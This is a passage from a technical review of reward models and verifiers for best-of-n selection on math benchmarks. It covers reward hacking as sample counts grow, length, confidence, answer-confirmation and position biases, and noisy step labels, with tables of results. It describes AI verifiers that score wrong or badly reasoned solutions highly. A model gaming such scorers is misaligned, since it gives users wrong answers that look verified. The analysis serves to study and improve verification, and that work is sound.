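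Part of the answer is that the decline can take a very large number of samples to begin. With the MATH figures, the turnover formula from the previous section gives a crossing point of about 4 samples for RAMO and 13 for RM-RB2, but roughly 25,000 for the Qwen3-8B reward model and more than a million for the Skywork model built on Llama. These estimates are orders of magnitude at best, because the inputs are rounded and describe a whole benchmark instead of single problems. They fit the finding that RAMO was especially prone to reward hacking. They also suggest that many cases that meet the theory's conditions for a decline would never reach one in practice.

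A wide spread can also come from a long tail of low scores. On Llama's wrong GSM8K solutions, the scores of all six reward models had their longer tail on the low side. Some of the extra spread therefore comes from solutions that scored very badly, which best-of-n never picks. Pythia's wrong solutions to MATH problems were more dangerous, because the longer tail was on the high side for four of the six reward models. A bell curve misses this difference because its tails are equal. It also fit some of the data poorly. For the Qwen3-8B reward model's scores on Pythia's wrong MATH solutions, a bell curve passed a standard test of fit in 9% of cases, compared with 41% for a skewed version.

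Stopping earlier should help if drawing too many samples is a major source of error. Yano and colleagues tried a rule that fits two bell curves to the scores and stops when the curves predict that further sampling will do harm. With a planned maximum of 8,192 samples, the rule changed overall accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points for the four reward models in the first table, and it saved between 21% and 32% of the samples. In the hacking cases, it raised accuracy for the Qwen3-1.7B reward model from 3.7% to 7.9%. A better rule might gain more, but on these data, sampling too much mainly wasted computation.

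### Easy problems

Averages over a benchmark can hide opposite effects on easy and hard problems. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined easy and hard problems separately in *Fixing the Broken Compass*. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as generators, and an outcome reward model and a process reward model from Skywork as verifiers, all from 2024. The outcome reward model scored 96.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. This was ten points above GPT-4.

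Li and colleagues first sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten attempts. The easiest group contains problems it solved nine or ten times, and the hardest contains those it solved once or never. With 128 samples per problem, the accuracies in percent were as follows.

| Difficulty | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, outcome reward model | Best-of-128, process reward model |
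|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

Compared with majority voting, the process reward model lost 40 problems in the two easiest groups and won 22 in the hardest. It scored 88.3% in the easiest group, where Qwen2.5-3B got at least nine attempts in ten right, so submitting a random trace would have done about as well or slightly better. The reward model ranked a wrong trace first on 19 of the 163 problems in that group, even though few of the 128 traces for each problem were wrong. If Qwen2.5-3B solves a problem 95% of the time, for example, only about six traces are wrong.

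The comparison with majority voting is not entirely fair, because the problems are grouped by how often the generator solves them. When the generator solves a problem nine times in ten, the vote is almost always right, so the reward model can hardly do better. In the hardest group, the vote is almost always wrong, so the reward model can hardly do worse. Li and colleagues partly address this by repeating the comparison with the benchmark's own difficulty levels, which do not depend on the generator, and they found a weaker version of the same pattern. At the easiest level, the vote got 93% right, the outcome reward model 86% and the process reward model 79%. At the hardest level, the figures were 37%, 38% and 46%.

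Whether a reward model hurts on easy problems depends on the model and the benchmark. On GSM8K, the same process reward model did slightly worse than the vote in the easiest group (98.3% against 99.7%), but better in every other group and overall (87.8% against 83.2%). The outcome reward model did worse than the vote in the three easiest groups and better in the two hardest.

### Larger samples and rare mistakes

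Li and colleagues also conclude that reward models get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the sample grows, but their evidence for this is weaker. With Qwen2.5-3B and the outcome reward model on MATH, best-of-n scored 64% with 16 samples, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. The four-point drop from 32 to 128 samples is well within the variation between runs, since five runs of best-of-n with the process reward model on MATH ranged from 61% to 70%. The difficulty table above also gives 67.8% for what appears to be the same setting at 128 samples. Their separate observation that accuracy stops improving at about 30 samples, while coverage keeps growing, is more reliable.

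They also counted how often the selected answer changed from right to wrong as they drew more samples. The count grew with *n*, and faster for the reward models than for majority voting. New wrong traces therefore do displace correct ones, but this doesn't establish a net loss, because when accuracy plateaus, about as many selections must change from wrong to right.

For each problem, Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring wrong trace and counted how many traces had the same final answer. On most problems there were fewer than five, and common wrong answers rarely scored highest. They call this an "inverse long-tail phenomenon". They attribute it to reward models learning from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, which cover only a small part of what a generator can produce. Larger samples contain more unusual responses, and some of these score far too high. Cobbe and colleagues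 suspected something similar. It would also explain why majority voting avoids the problem, since a rare answer never wins a vote. Li and colleagues based their remedy on a score-weighted vote for the same reason.

The count needs a baseline, though. Suppose a problem has 40 wrong traces, 15 with the same answer and 25 with answers that each appear once. A verifier that scored wrong traces at random would still put a one-off answer on top 25 times out of 40. Evidence that reward models favour rare mistakes would require rare answers to make up a larger share of the top-scored wrong traces than of all wrong traces, but the count covers only the top-scored ones. The finding does establish that the mistakes that win best-of-n are mostly not the generator's common ones, but it doesn't establish whether rarity itself raises the score.

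An experiment with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, suggests the same thing. As Li and colleagues raised the temperature, best-of-n accuracy fell steadily, while coverage and majority voting held up until it passed 0.9. The wrong answers also became more varied. So the samples still contained correct answers, but the reward models picked them less often. Some of the loss could still come from the generator, because a higher temperature can make correct traces rarer, which hurts best-of-n, without changing which answer is most common.

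### Different selectors, same candidates

Iyengar compared several ways of selecting from identical sets of candidates, so differences in coverage could not affect the results. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 100 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and to each of 646 questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. One selector submitted the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, a 2025 system that combines the outputs of many weak verifiers into a single score. Another called a randomly chosen judge from a panel of eight on each candidate, then submitted a random candidate from those that passed.

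With 4 to 64 candidates, the Weaver score selected a correct answer on 86–93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for judges. On GPQA, its result was about 43%, below the 46–49% for a single judge call per candidate. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the judges' GPQA result by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates, but made almost no difference on MATH-500.

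Weaver was thus the best selector on the mathematics benchmark, where its top scores were more reliable than the judges' approval, and the worst on the science benchmark, where they were less reliable. Iyengar concludes that the selector should be chosen by running a small labelled trial on the task at hand.

Picking the top score also worked well for software repair. A software agent made up to 16 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a language-model verifier scored the patches. Submitting the top-scored patch beat all three fixed acceptance thresholds that Iyengar tried. It led the best of them by 1.8 percentage points with one attempt and 4.4 points with 16. One reason is that a threshold can reject every attempt, while best-of-n always submits something. Sixteen attempts is far fewer than the hundreds at which Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline.

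### Scattered scores or inflated ones?

By contrast, *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats verifier scores as informative indicators of correctness. It presents a system that decides for each query which model to use and how many solutions to sample. The generators are six Qwen3 models from 2025, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model related to the process reward model that Li and colleagues tested, scores each step, and the system submits the solution with the highest average score. The system also stops generating a solution if perfect scores on all remaining steps could not raise its average above that of the best finished solution.

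If wrong answers' scores vary widely, those answers can fill the upper tail of the score distribution, from which best-of-n chooses. Trusting the top-scored answer can therefore be a mistake even when the verifier doesn't score wrong answers systematically high.

A verifier's AUROC, the usual summary of its accuracy, does not show whether selection gets worse as more answers are sampled. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Two verifiers with bell-shaped scores could both have an AUROC of 0.81 and score correct traces 1.58 points higher on average. Suppose the first has a standard deviation of 1.5 for correct traces and 1 for wrong ones, and the second has the reverse. If half the traces are correct, best-of-2 succeeds 65.5% of the time with either verifier. Best-of-64 succeeds more than 99% of the time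 with the first, but about 75% of the time with the second, because its scores for wrong traces are more spread out.

Reporting the spread of the wrong scores alongside the AUROC helps only if the scores follow bell curves. Yano and colleagues found lopsided distributions, so this assumption is risky. The more direct test is to measure how often the top-scored trace for each problem is correct as *n* grows, using fresh samples when *n* is large. Huang and colleagues ran at most 64 candidates in parallel. In the less favourable of the two examples, the crossing point calculated from the turnover formula is about 150 samples, so best-of-64 would still look like a clear improvement on a single attempt.

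## What besides correctness raises a solution's score?

To find out which properties of a solution affect a reward model's score, researchers change one property, keep correctness fixed as far as they can, and compare the scores before and after.

A property can raise scores without making best-of-n choose wrong answers. Suppose correct traces score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A correct trace then outscores a wrong one 76% of the time. If the verifier also rewards an irrelevant property that adds the same amount of independent variation to both groups, that figure drops to 69%, but best-of-n still picks a correct trace almost every time when n is large. If the property varies only among wrong traces, it spreads out their scores, and best-of-n eventually picks a wrong trace as n grows. The damage therefore depends on both which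 traces have the property and how strongly the verifier rewards it, but most experiments measure only how strongly it is rewarded.

### Internal consistency

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, examined how much reward models for mathematics depend on the problem statement. They used four small open models from 2024: two process reward models from Skywork, and one outcome and one process reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Each model scored a set of solutions, then scored them again after the researchers changed its input. In some tests, they changed only the problem statement, by deleting it, swapping it for another problem's, or filling it with random numbers. In others, they removed the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything but the final answer.

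Deleting the problem statement generally changed the scores least. Putting random numbers in it changed them more, especially on GSM8K, and so did cutting the solution down to its final answer. The next table shows how some of these changes affected best-of-n accuracy, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and two harder mathematics benchmarks and given in percent. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama models chose among 8 solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model.

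| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model, 1.5B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Statement and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Statement deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps deleted | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's statement | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

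In the Llama columns, both reward models kept roughly three-quarters of the gain from selection when the problem statement was removed. The outcome reward model kept 7.4 of 10.4 points, and the process reward model kept 6.3 of 8.2. The Skywork column is less informative because selection gained only two points there even with the problem statement.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness". But a sound verifier would also produce some of their results. A solution that is right for 12 apples is wrong for 57, so its score should change when the numbers in the statement do. Deleting the second half of a solution removes its final answer, which is the best evidence of whether it is correct. If the Llama models' scores did not depend on the statement, giving the models the wrong one would have made no difference, but it eliminated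 the whole benefit of selection. Solutions also tend to include the problem's numbers and the name of the quantity being calculated, so a reader can often reconstruct the problem from the solution.

A more cautious reading is that these models check whether their whole input is consistent, and the problem statement is only one part of that input. This would explain how a coherent solution to a misread problem can score well. Take the problem "A baker makes 60 rolls and sells three-quarters of them. How many are left?" A trace that calculates 60 × 3/4 = 45 and submits 45 uses the right numbers and makes no arithmetic mistake, but it gives the number of rolls sold instead of the number left. An arithmetic slip, by contrast, leaves a contradiction within the trace, which a verifier can find without looking at the statement.

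Xu and colleagues did not test misreadings of this kind; their random numbers and swapped statements create much cruder mismatches. On their benchmarks, however, deleting the problem statement lowered the Llama outcome model's score by 6 points on GSM8K's word problems and by 2.4 points on MATH-500, where problems are often stated in symbols. The process model's score fell by 4.5 and 2.2 points. These models may therefore use the statement most where misreading is easiest. This suggests that they catch some misreadings, but the scores don't show how many they miss.

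Process reward models can also give too high a score to individual steps that are plausible but wrong. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to training data that contains more correct steps than incorrect ones.

### Length

To separate length from quality, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened every step in existing solutions to mathematics problems. They either repeated the step word for word or had DeepSeek-V3 write a longer version, with instructions to leave any mistakes in place. They checked 300 of the pairs by hand and found that the meaning was preserved in 95.3%. The same process reward model consistently scored the longer steps higher than the originals. A verifier could reasonably reward a rewritten step if it explains the reasoning more fully, but repeating a step adds nothing that would justify a higher score.

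Their remedy adds a second, much smaller model, the bias estimator, which learns to produce an output that tracks the length of a step. Random noise in its input keeps it from learning much about what the step means. The corrected score of a step can be written as

$$r^* = \sigma(b)\,(r - c) - \alpha \ell,$$

where *r* is the reward model's score between 0 and 1, σ(*b*) is the estimator's output on the same scale, ℓ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the step, and *c* and α are constants. A value of about 1.1 for *c* worked well for all the generators. The bracket is then always negative, so if the estimator's output rises with length, a longer step loses more.

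Suppose a 50-token step scores 0.90 and a padded 100-token version scores 0.95, and the estimator outputs 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With *c* at 1.1 and α at 0.0001, the corrected scores are −0.065 for the short step and −0.085 for the padded one, so the short step now ranks higher. In the full version of the method, the two models train together, and training also penalises the reward model for any correlation between its scores and step length.

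In the test, each problem had 16 candidate solutions, made up of eight originals and a lengthened version of each. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the top-scored solution was correct. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems. The three models that generated the solutions date from 2023 and 2024.

| Generator | MATH-500, uncorrected | MATH-500, corrected | GSM-Plus, uncorrected | GSM-Plus, corrected |
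|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 | 37.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 60.3 |

With two stronger generators from 2025, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The method also cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH-500. This figure exaggerates the benefit because half of the candidates were padded copies. A verifier that always scored an original above its copy would choose much shorter solutions without changing any answers. Length bias lowers accuracy only when a long wrong solution outscores a shorter correct one, and the table suggests that this happened on a few percent of problems at most.

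Some of the gain could also come from retraining the reward model rather than from removing the bias. But when Zheng and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and added only the estimator and the length penalty, accuracy for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH-500 reached 48.0%. The same additions raised accuracy by 4 points when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored that generator's solutions, but lowered it by about a point when EurusPRM scored solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Length also carries some information about correctness. Making the length penalty a thousand times stronger cut accuracy for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 49.2% to 38.8%.

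Other verifiers prefer shorter solutions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five outcome reward models by comparing a wrong solution to each GSM8K question with two correct ones. The wrong solution averaged 184 words, the concise correct one 171, and the wordy correct one 477. A model from 2023 could not tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually preferred the wordy correct solution to the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to rank the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Few generators pad a solution to nearly three times its normal length, so the effect on ordinary solutions is probably smaller.

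Researchers reduced both kinds of bias without retraining the reward model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for wordy and for concise correct solutions, then removed that component before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions, and accuracy on the concise ones held up.

The number of steps in a solution can affect its score even if the length of each step does not. In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), GPT-5-mini judged single steps from PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had labelled every step. It was too strict overall, and stricter towards the end of a solution. The paper's figures imply that it rejected about 16% of the steps that people had marked as sound. If those mistakes were independent, a flawless five-step solution would have no steps rejected 43% of the time,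 and a flawless ten-step solution 18% of the time. A selection rule that scores a solution by its worst step would then favour solutions with fewer steps, even though the judge does not score length itself.

Confident wording can also raise a solution's score. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers put the hedge before the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. This bias might help select correct answers from ordinary traces if generators hedge more often when they are wrong.

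### The final answer

A correct final answer can make a verifier overlook bad reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. They started with correct solutions from GSM8K, MATH and a newer collection, and introduced one of four flaws:

- They deleted a necessary fact from the problem, so that the solution had to invent it.
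- They removed an essential step.
- They shuffled the steps into a random order.
- They had a language model replace the reasoning with circular assertions.

Nine language models, released between 2024 and 2026, graded these solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples showing that such flaws should lose marks. Any score below 3 counted as catching the flaw. As controls, the models also graded flawless solutions and solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer. So did 195 people in the United States and a process reward model from 2025.

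| Grader | Caught the flaw, right answer | Caught the flaw, wrong answer | Gave full marks to flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 25–83% | 97% or more | 91–97% |
| People | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% | 94% | 79% |

The 25% is for OpenAI's o1, the oldest of the OpenAI models. GPT-5 caught 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83%. Each of these models solved at least 94.7% of the problems when asked to.

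People solved 81% of their problems and caught 75% of the flaws, a much smaller gap. The comparison favours them somewhat, since they saw only GSM8K problems and the models did worse on the harder MATH ones. People were also stricter overall, marking down 17% of the flawless solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. They marked down flawed solutions 58 percentage points more often than flawless ones, compared with at least 42 points for GPT-5, so part of their lead over GPT-5 in catching flaws came from a general readiness to deduct marks.

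Some of the flaws are also minor. The models caught most of the circular arguments, but many missed shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. People did little better than chance on missing steps. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between stops without writing down 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap but gave full marks. Many teachers would do the same, although the instructions ruled it out.

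Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to "answer confirmation bias", in which the grader works out the answer itself, sees that the solution's answer matches, and then excuses or overlooks flaws in the reasoning. To test this in four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models, they first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes learned to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid from cases that the model had graded correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right on 89% of new cases that the model had graded correctly, but on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that had fooled the model.

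Sun and colleagues infer that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, since that verdict was correct in every training case. Such a probe would fail on the solutions the model misjudged. A probe trained on all the cases, including the misjudged ones, avoids this problem, but its results are mixed. For GPT-oss-20B, it stayed near chance on the misjudged solutions but recognised 84% of all shuffled solutions as flawed, compared with 23% for the model's own verdicts. The model apparently had information about the disordered steps that its verdicts did not reflect.

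The patching experiment gives stronger evidence that the answer itself affects the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct, added 1 to the final answer, and recorded the model's activations at the answer's position. They then ran the model on the original solution and substituted the recorded activations at that position, so the model processed the same reasoning as if the answer were wrong. Its verdict changed from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The right answer was therefore one cause of the original acceptance. The models may still have missed the flawed reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B rejected the altered solution because of a coefficient of 22 that should have been 21.

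These results show verifiers accepting bad reasoning, not wrong answers. If a problem asks only for a number, best-of-n can choose a badly argued solution without harm as long as the number is right. Checking the answer first may even be a good strategy, given the models' 97% on wrong answers. In a proof, however, the user wants the reasoning, so a verifier that accepts a flawed proof because its conclusion is true has accepted a wrong solution.

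A verifier that judges traces by comparing them with its own answer would favour a wrong numerical answer only if it had reached the same one. If it works out 36 when the answer is 42, it might approve traces ending in 36, whatever their reasoning, and reject correct ones. The models in this experiment solved nearly all the problems, so there were few such cases. These cases should be more common on problems the verifier finds hard, and more common still if it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator.

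Weaker models can also miss a wrong answer entirely. When Sun and colleagues changed the final answer in the text to one that was off by 1, Qwen3-235B kept its favourable verdict in 13% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so in half. The model had already wrongly accepted all of these solutions once, so the rates for ordinary wrong solutions are probably lower.

### Position in a list

Some judges see all the candidates at once and pick one, and their choice can depend on the order of the options. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured this with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight solutions to each question, each ending in the letter of an option. A second model then received frames from the video and the eight proposed letters, and chose an answer.

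Bias was measured by how much more often a verifier picked option A than A was correct. On EgoSchema, a benchmark with five options per question, the weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision from 2024, picked A 4.4 percentage points too often when it saw 16 frames and 8.0 points too often when it saw 48. Option E was correct 23.4% of the time, but with 48 frames Phi picked it 10 points less often than that. No stronger verifier favoured A by more than 1.4 points. Across five benchmarks, only Phi had preferences for A that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

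Most of Phi's bias towards A came from replies that gave only a letter instead of the requested format. These replies favoured A by 7 to 32 points, depending on the benchmark and the number of frames, while replies in the requested format showed no significant preference for A. The questions themselves do not explain the bias, because InternVL3-38B, a stronger verifier, showed no such preference on the video questions that Phi had answered with only a letter.

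A limit on output length made Qwen3.5-27B, a more capable model, appear to favour option A on two benchmarks when it served as its own verifier. The limit had been cutting its replies short, and the preference disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

Stronger verifiers still showed some position effects. In 21 of 22 combinations of verifier and benchmark, including those with the most capable models, the verifier picked the last option less often than that option was correct. The shortfall for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Video-Holmes benchmark was 1.6 points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter, because the first option was always labelled A. Fein and colleagues also report position bias in current text reward models, with both multiple-choice and free-form answers.

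Position bias explains only part of Phi's poor results. On Video-Holmes, Phi chose correctly 51.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a majority vote over the same eight solutions, and it trailed the vote even when its replies were in the requested format. When the candidates are free-form solutions, a designer can shuffle them before each judgment so that the bias doesn't favour the same candidate every time. The other properties in this section are harder to randomise because they are part of the solution itself.

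## How does training teach a reward model to credit wrong steps?

A reward model learns from labelled solutions. Few developers can pay people to check every step of several hundred thousand solutions, so most use automatic labels, which contain mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it.

### Labels from the final answer

The cheapest labels, like those Cobbe and colleagues used, depend only on the final answer, so they count lucky guesses as good reasoning. How common lucky guesses are depends on the task. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, studied an extreme case, the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, which each require several facts. Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, answered 59% correctly. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, found valid reasoning behind only 19% of those correct answers. If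 all the solutions with wrong answers were also flawed, then flawed solutions reached the right answer 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained three verifiers that differed only in their positive examples. The first learned from solutions that GPT-4 had approved, the second from any solution with a right answer, and the third from solutions whose wrong answers had been replaced with the right ones. Each verifier then chose among five solutions per question: one valid, two with a right answer but bad reasoning, and two with a wrong answer. The first verifier picked the valid solution much more often than the second, while the third did about as well as chance.

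As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced more of the ordinary training examples with approved ones, the verifier picked valid reasoning more often, but it picked right answers about as often as before. Training on the ordinary labels had led it to accept bad reasoning without making it noticeably worse at finding right answers. Some of the improvement in reasoning may reflect GPT-4's particular judgments, since GPT-4 chose the valid solutions for both training and testing, although its verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100.

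Their remedy doesn't use GPT-4 in training. Llama-2 compares eight correct-answer solutions in a pairwise knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the positive example. The resulting verifier picked the valid solution 39% of the time on StrategyQA, up from 30%, and 53% on a set of science questions, up from 39%. With larger tournaments, the winners became longer and the verifiers trained on them got worse at recognising valid reasoning, so a length bias in the judging had entered the training data.

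### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label individual steps without human annotators. A language model, called the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to and including the step being labelled, then writes *K* continuations. If *k* of them reach the right final answer, the soft label is *k*/*K*. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "wrong" if none does.

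This measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. One solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose seven of eight continuations reach 484, while one checks 481, corrects the mistake and reaches 40. The hard label for the false step is then "correct", because one continuation reached the right answer. A reward model trained on labels of this kind gave the step 88.9 out of 100.

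Because one success in eight continuations is enough for a "correct" label, a wrong step has a 57% chance of getting that label if the completer repairs the mistake one time in ten. If it repairs the mistake one time in four, the chance is 90%. On hard problems, the labels also err in the other direction. If the completer finishes a sound partial solution only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the sound step is labelled "wrong".

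A stronger completer fails less often after sound steps, but it also repairs more mistakes. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared sampled labels with human ones on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The sampled labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems the completer seldom solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the more capable completer, the labels placed the error too late mainly on problems it usually solved. With Llama-3.1-8B, the late labels were spread more evenly across problems.

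In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried requiring more successes before labelling a step correct, but this made matters worse. The higher threshold probably labels too many sound steps on hard problems as wrong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) nevertheless argues, from a simplified model of training, that positive steps with very few successes behave like mislabelled ones and do harm. Both findings can hold if discarding doubtful steps is better than relabelling them.

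### Sampled, judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each of four datasets and tested each model in two ways. In best-of-8, the model picked one of eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for each problem in seven benchmarks. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by accepting every solution.

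| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B), same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best ProcessBench score with the least data. Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so some of the other differences may come from the solutions. The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but the best-of-8 differences are small. A majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four.

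In addition to leniency, the model trained on sampled labels for the Qwen data apparently learned to doubt sound steps on hard problems, as expected from the arithmetic above. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, it located the error in just 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of correct ones. The model trained on a judge's labels for the same solutions located the error in 24.7% and passed 97.1%.

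Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-n can make a process reward model look better than it is. Generators sometimes reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a manual check found that this happens more often on harder benchmarks. If the only solution with the right answer contains a wrong step, a reward model that catches the mistake may pick a wrong answer instead, and so may score lower than a model that misses it. ProcessBench contains 259 such flawed solutions with right answers to problems from Omni-MATH, its hardest set. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them and the model trained on human labels in 28.2%, though their best-of-8 results differed by less than a point.

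Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each model gave its lowest score, since one low score can determine how a whole solution is judged. For four publicly available process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in over 40% of solutions. They conclude that tuning for best-of-n turns process reward models into outcome reward models. Sampled labels could produce the same pattern without tuning for best-of-n, because the label for a final step depends only on whether the answer is right. Indeed, for models trained on sampled labels, ranking solutions by the final step's score worked better than multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest.

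Best-of-n is therefore a poor test of whether the scores of individual steps mean what they are supposed to mean.

### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where its first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and a model trained on the remainder did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter on a larger dataset to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote in best-of-8 by 1.4 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues later retrained this process reward model. However, the filter can't remove an error in the labels if the judge and the continuations both make it.

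Xie and colleagues instead had a language model disregard any successful continuation that had succeeded by correcting the step in question. With one general-purpose 7-billion-parameter completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 68%. They then retrained the reward model several times, each time replacing any label that differed strongly from the model's own score. The table shows the effect on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator.

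| Selection method | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, sampled labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Reward model, self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Reward model, also retrained on its own scores | 57.4 | 75.9 |
| Majority vote | – | 75.8 |
| Single answer without random sampling | – | 72.7 |

The reward model trained on the uncleaned labels did worse than no selection, and the full procedure only matched the majority vote. Retraining a model on its own scores is also risky if its errors are systematic, because a confident mistake can overwrite a correct label.

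Ding and colleagues corrected for problem difficulty by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. They report a rise on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct prompted as a judge, with no reward-model training, so most of the rise may come from training a reward model at all rather than from the correction. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, Ding and colleagues' method scored 29.1 and plain sampled labels scored 27.8, although that test may not have reproduced the original method's selection of training data.

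### Too many correct steps

Accurate labels can still be imbalanced. Agrawal and colleagues count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions. For example, a solution that goes wrong at its seventh step supplies six correct steps and one wrong one.

Process reward models usually learn by cross-entropy, a training objective that treats each step separately and pulls its score towards the fraction of similar steps labelled correct. A model that had learned nothing about mathematics would give every step 0.73, the share of correct steps in the training data. A better model still starts from odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of "correct", so a step must look more than 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of right ones before its score drops below 0.5.

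Agrawal and colleagues compare models from 2024 and 2025 on PRMBench, and most of them accept too many steps. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on each kind of step.

| Model | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.36 | 30.66 |
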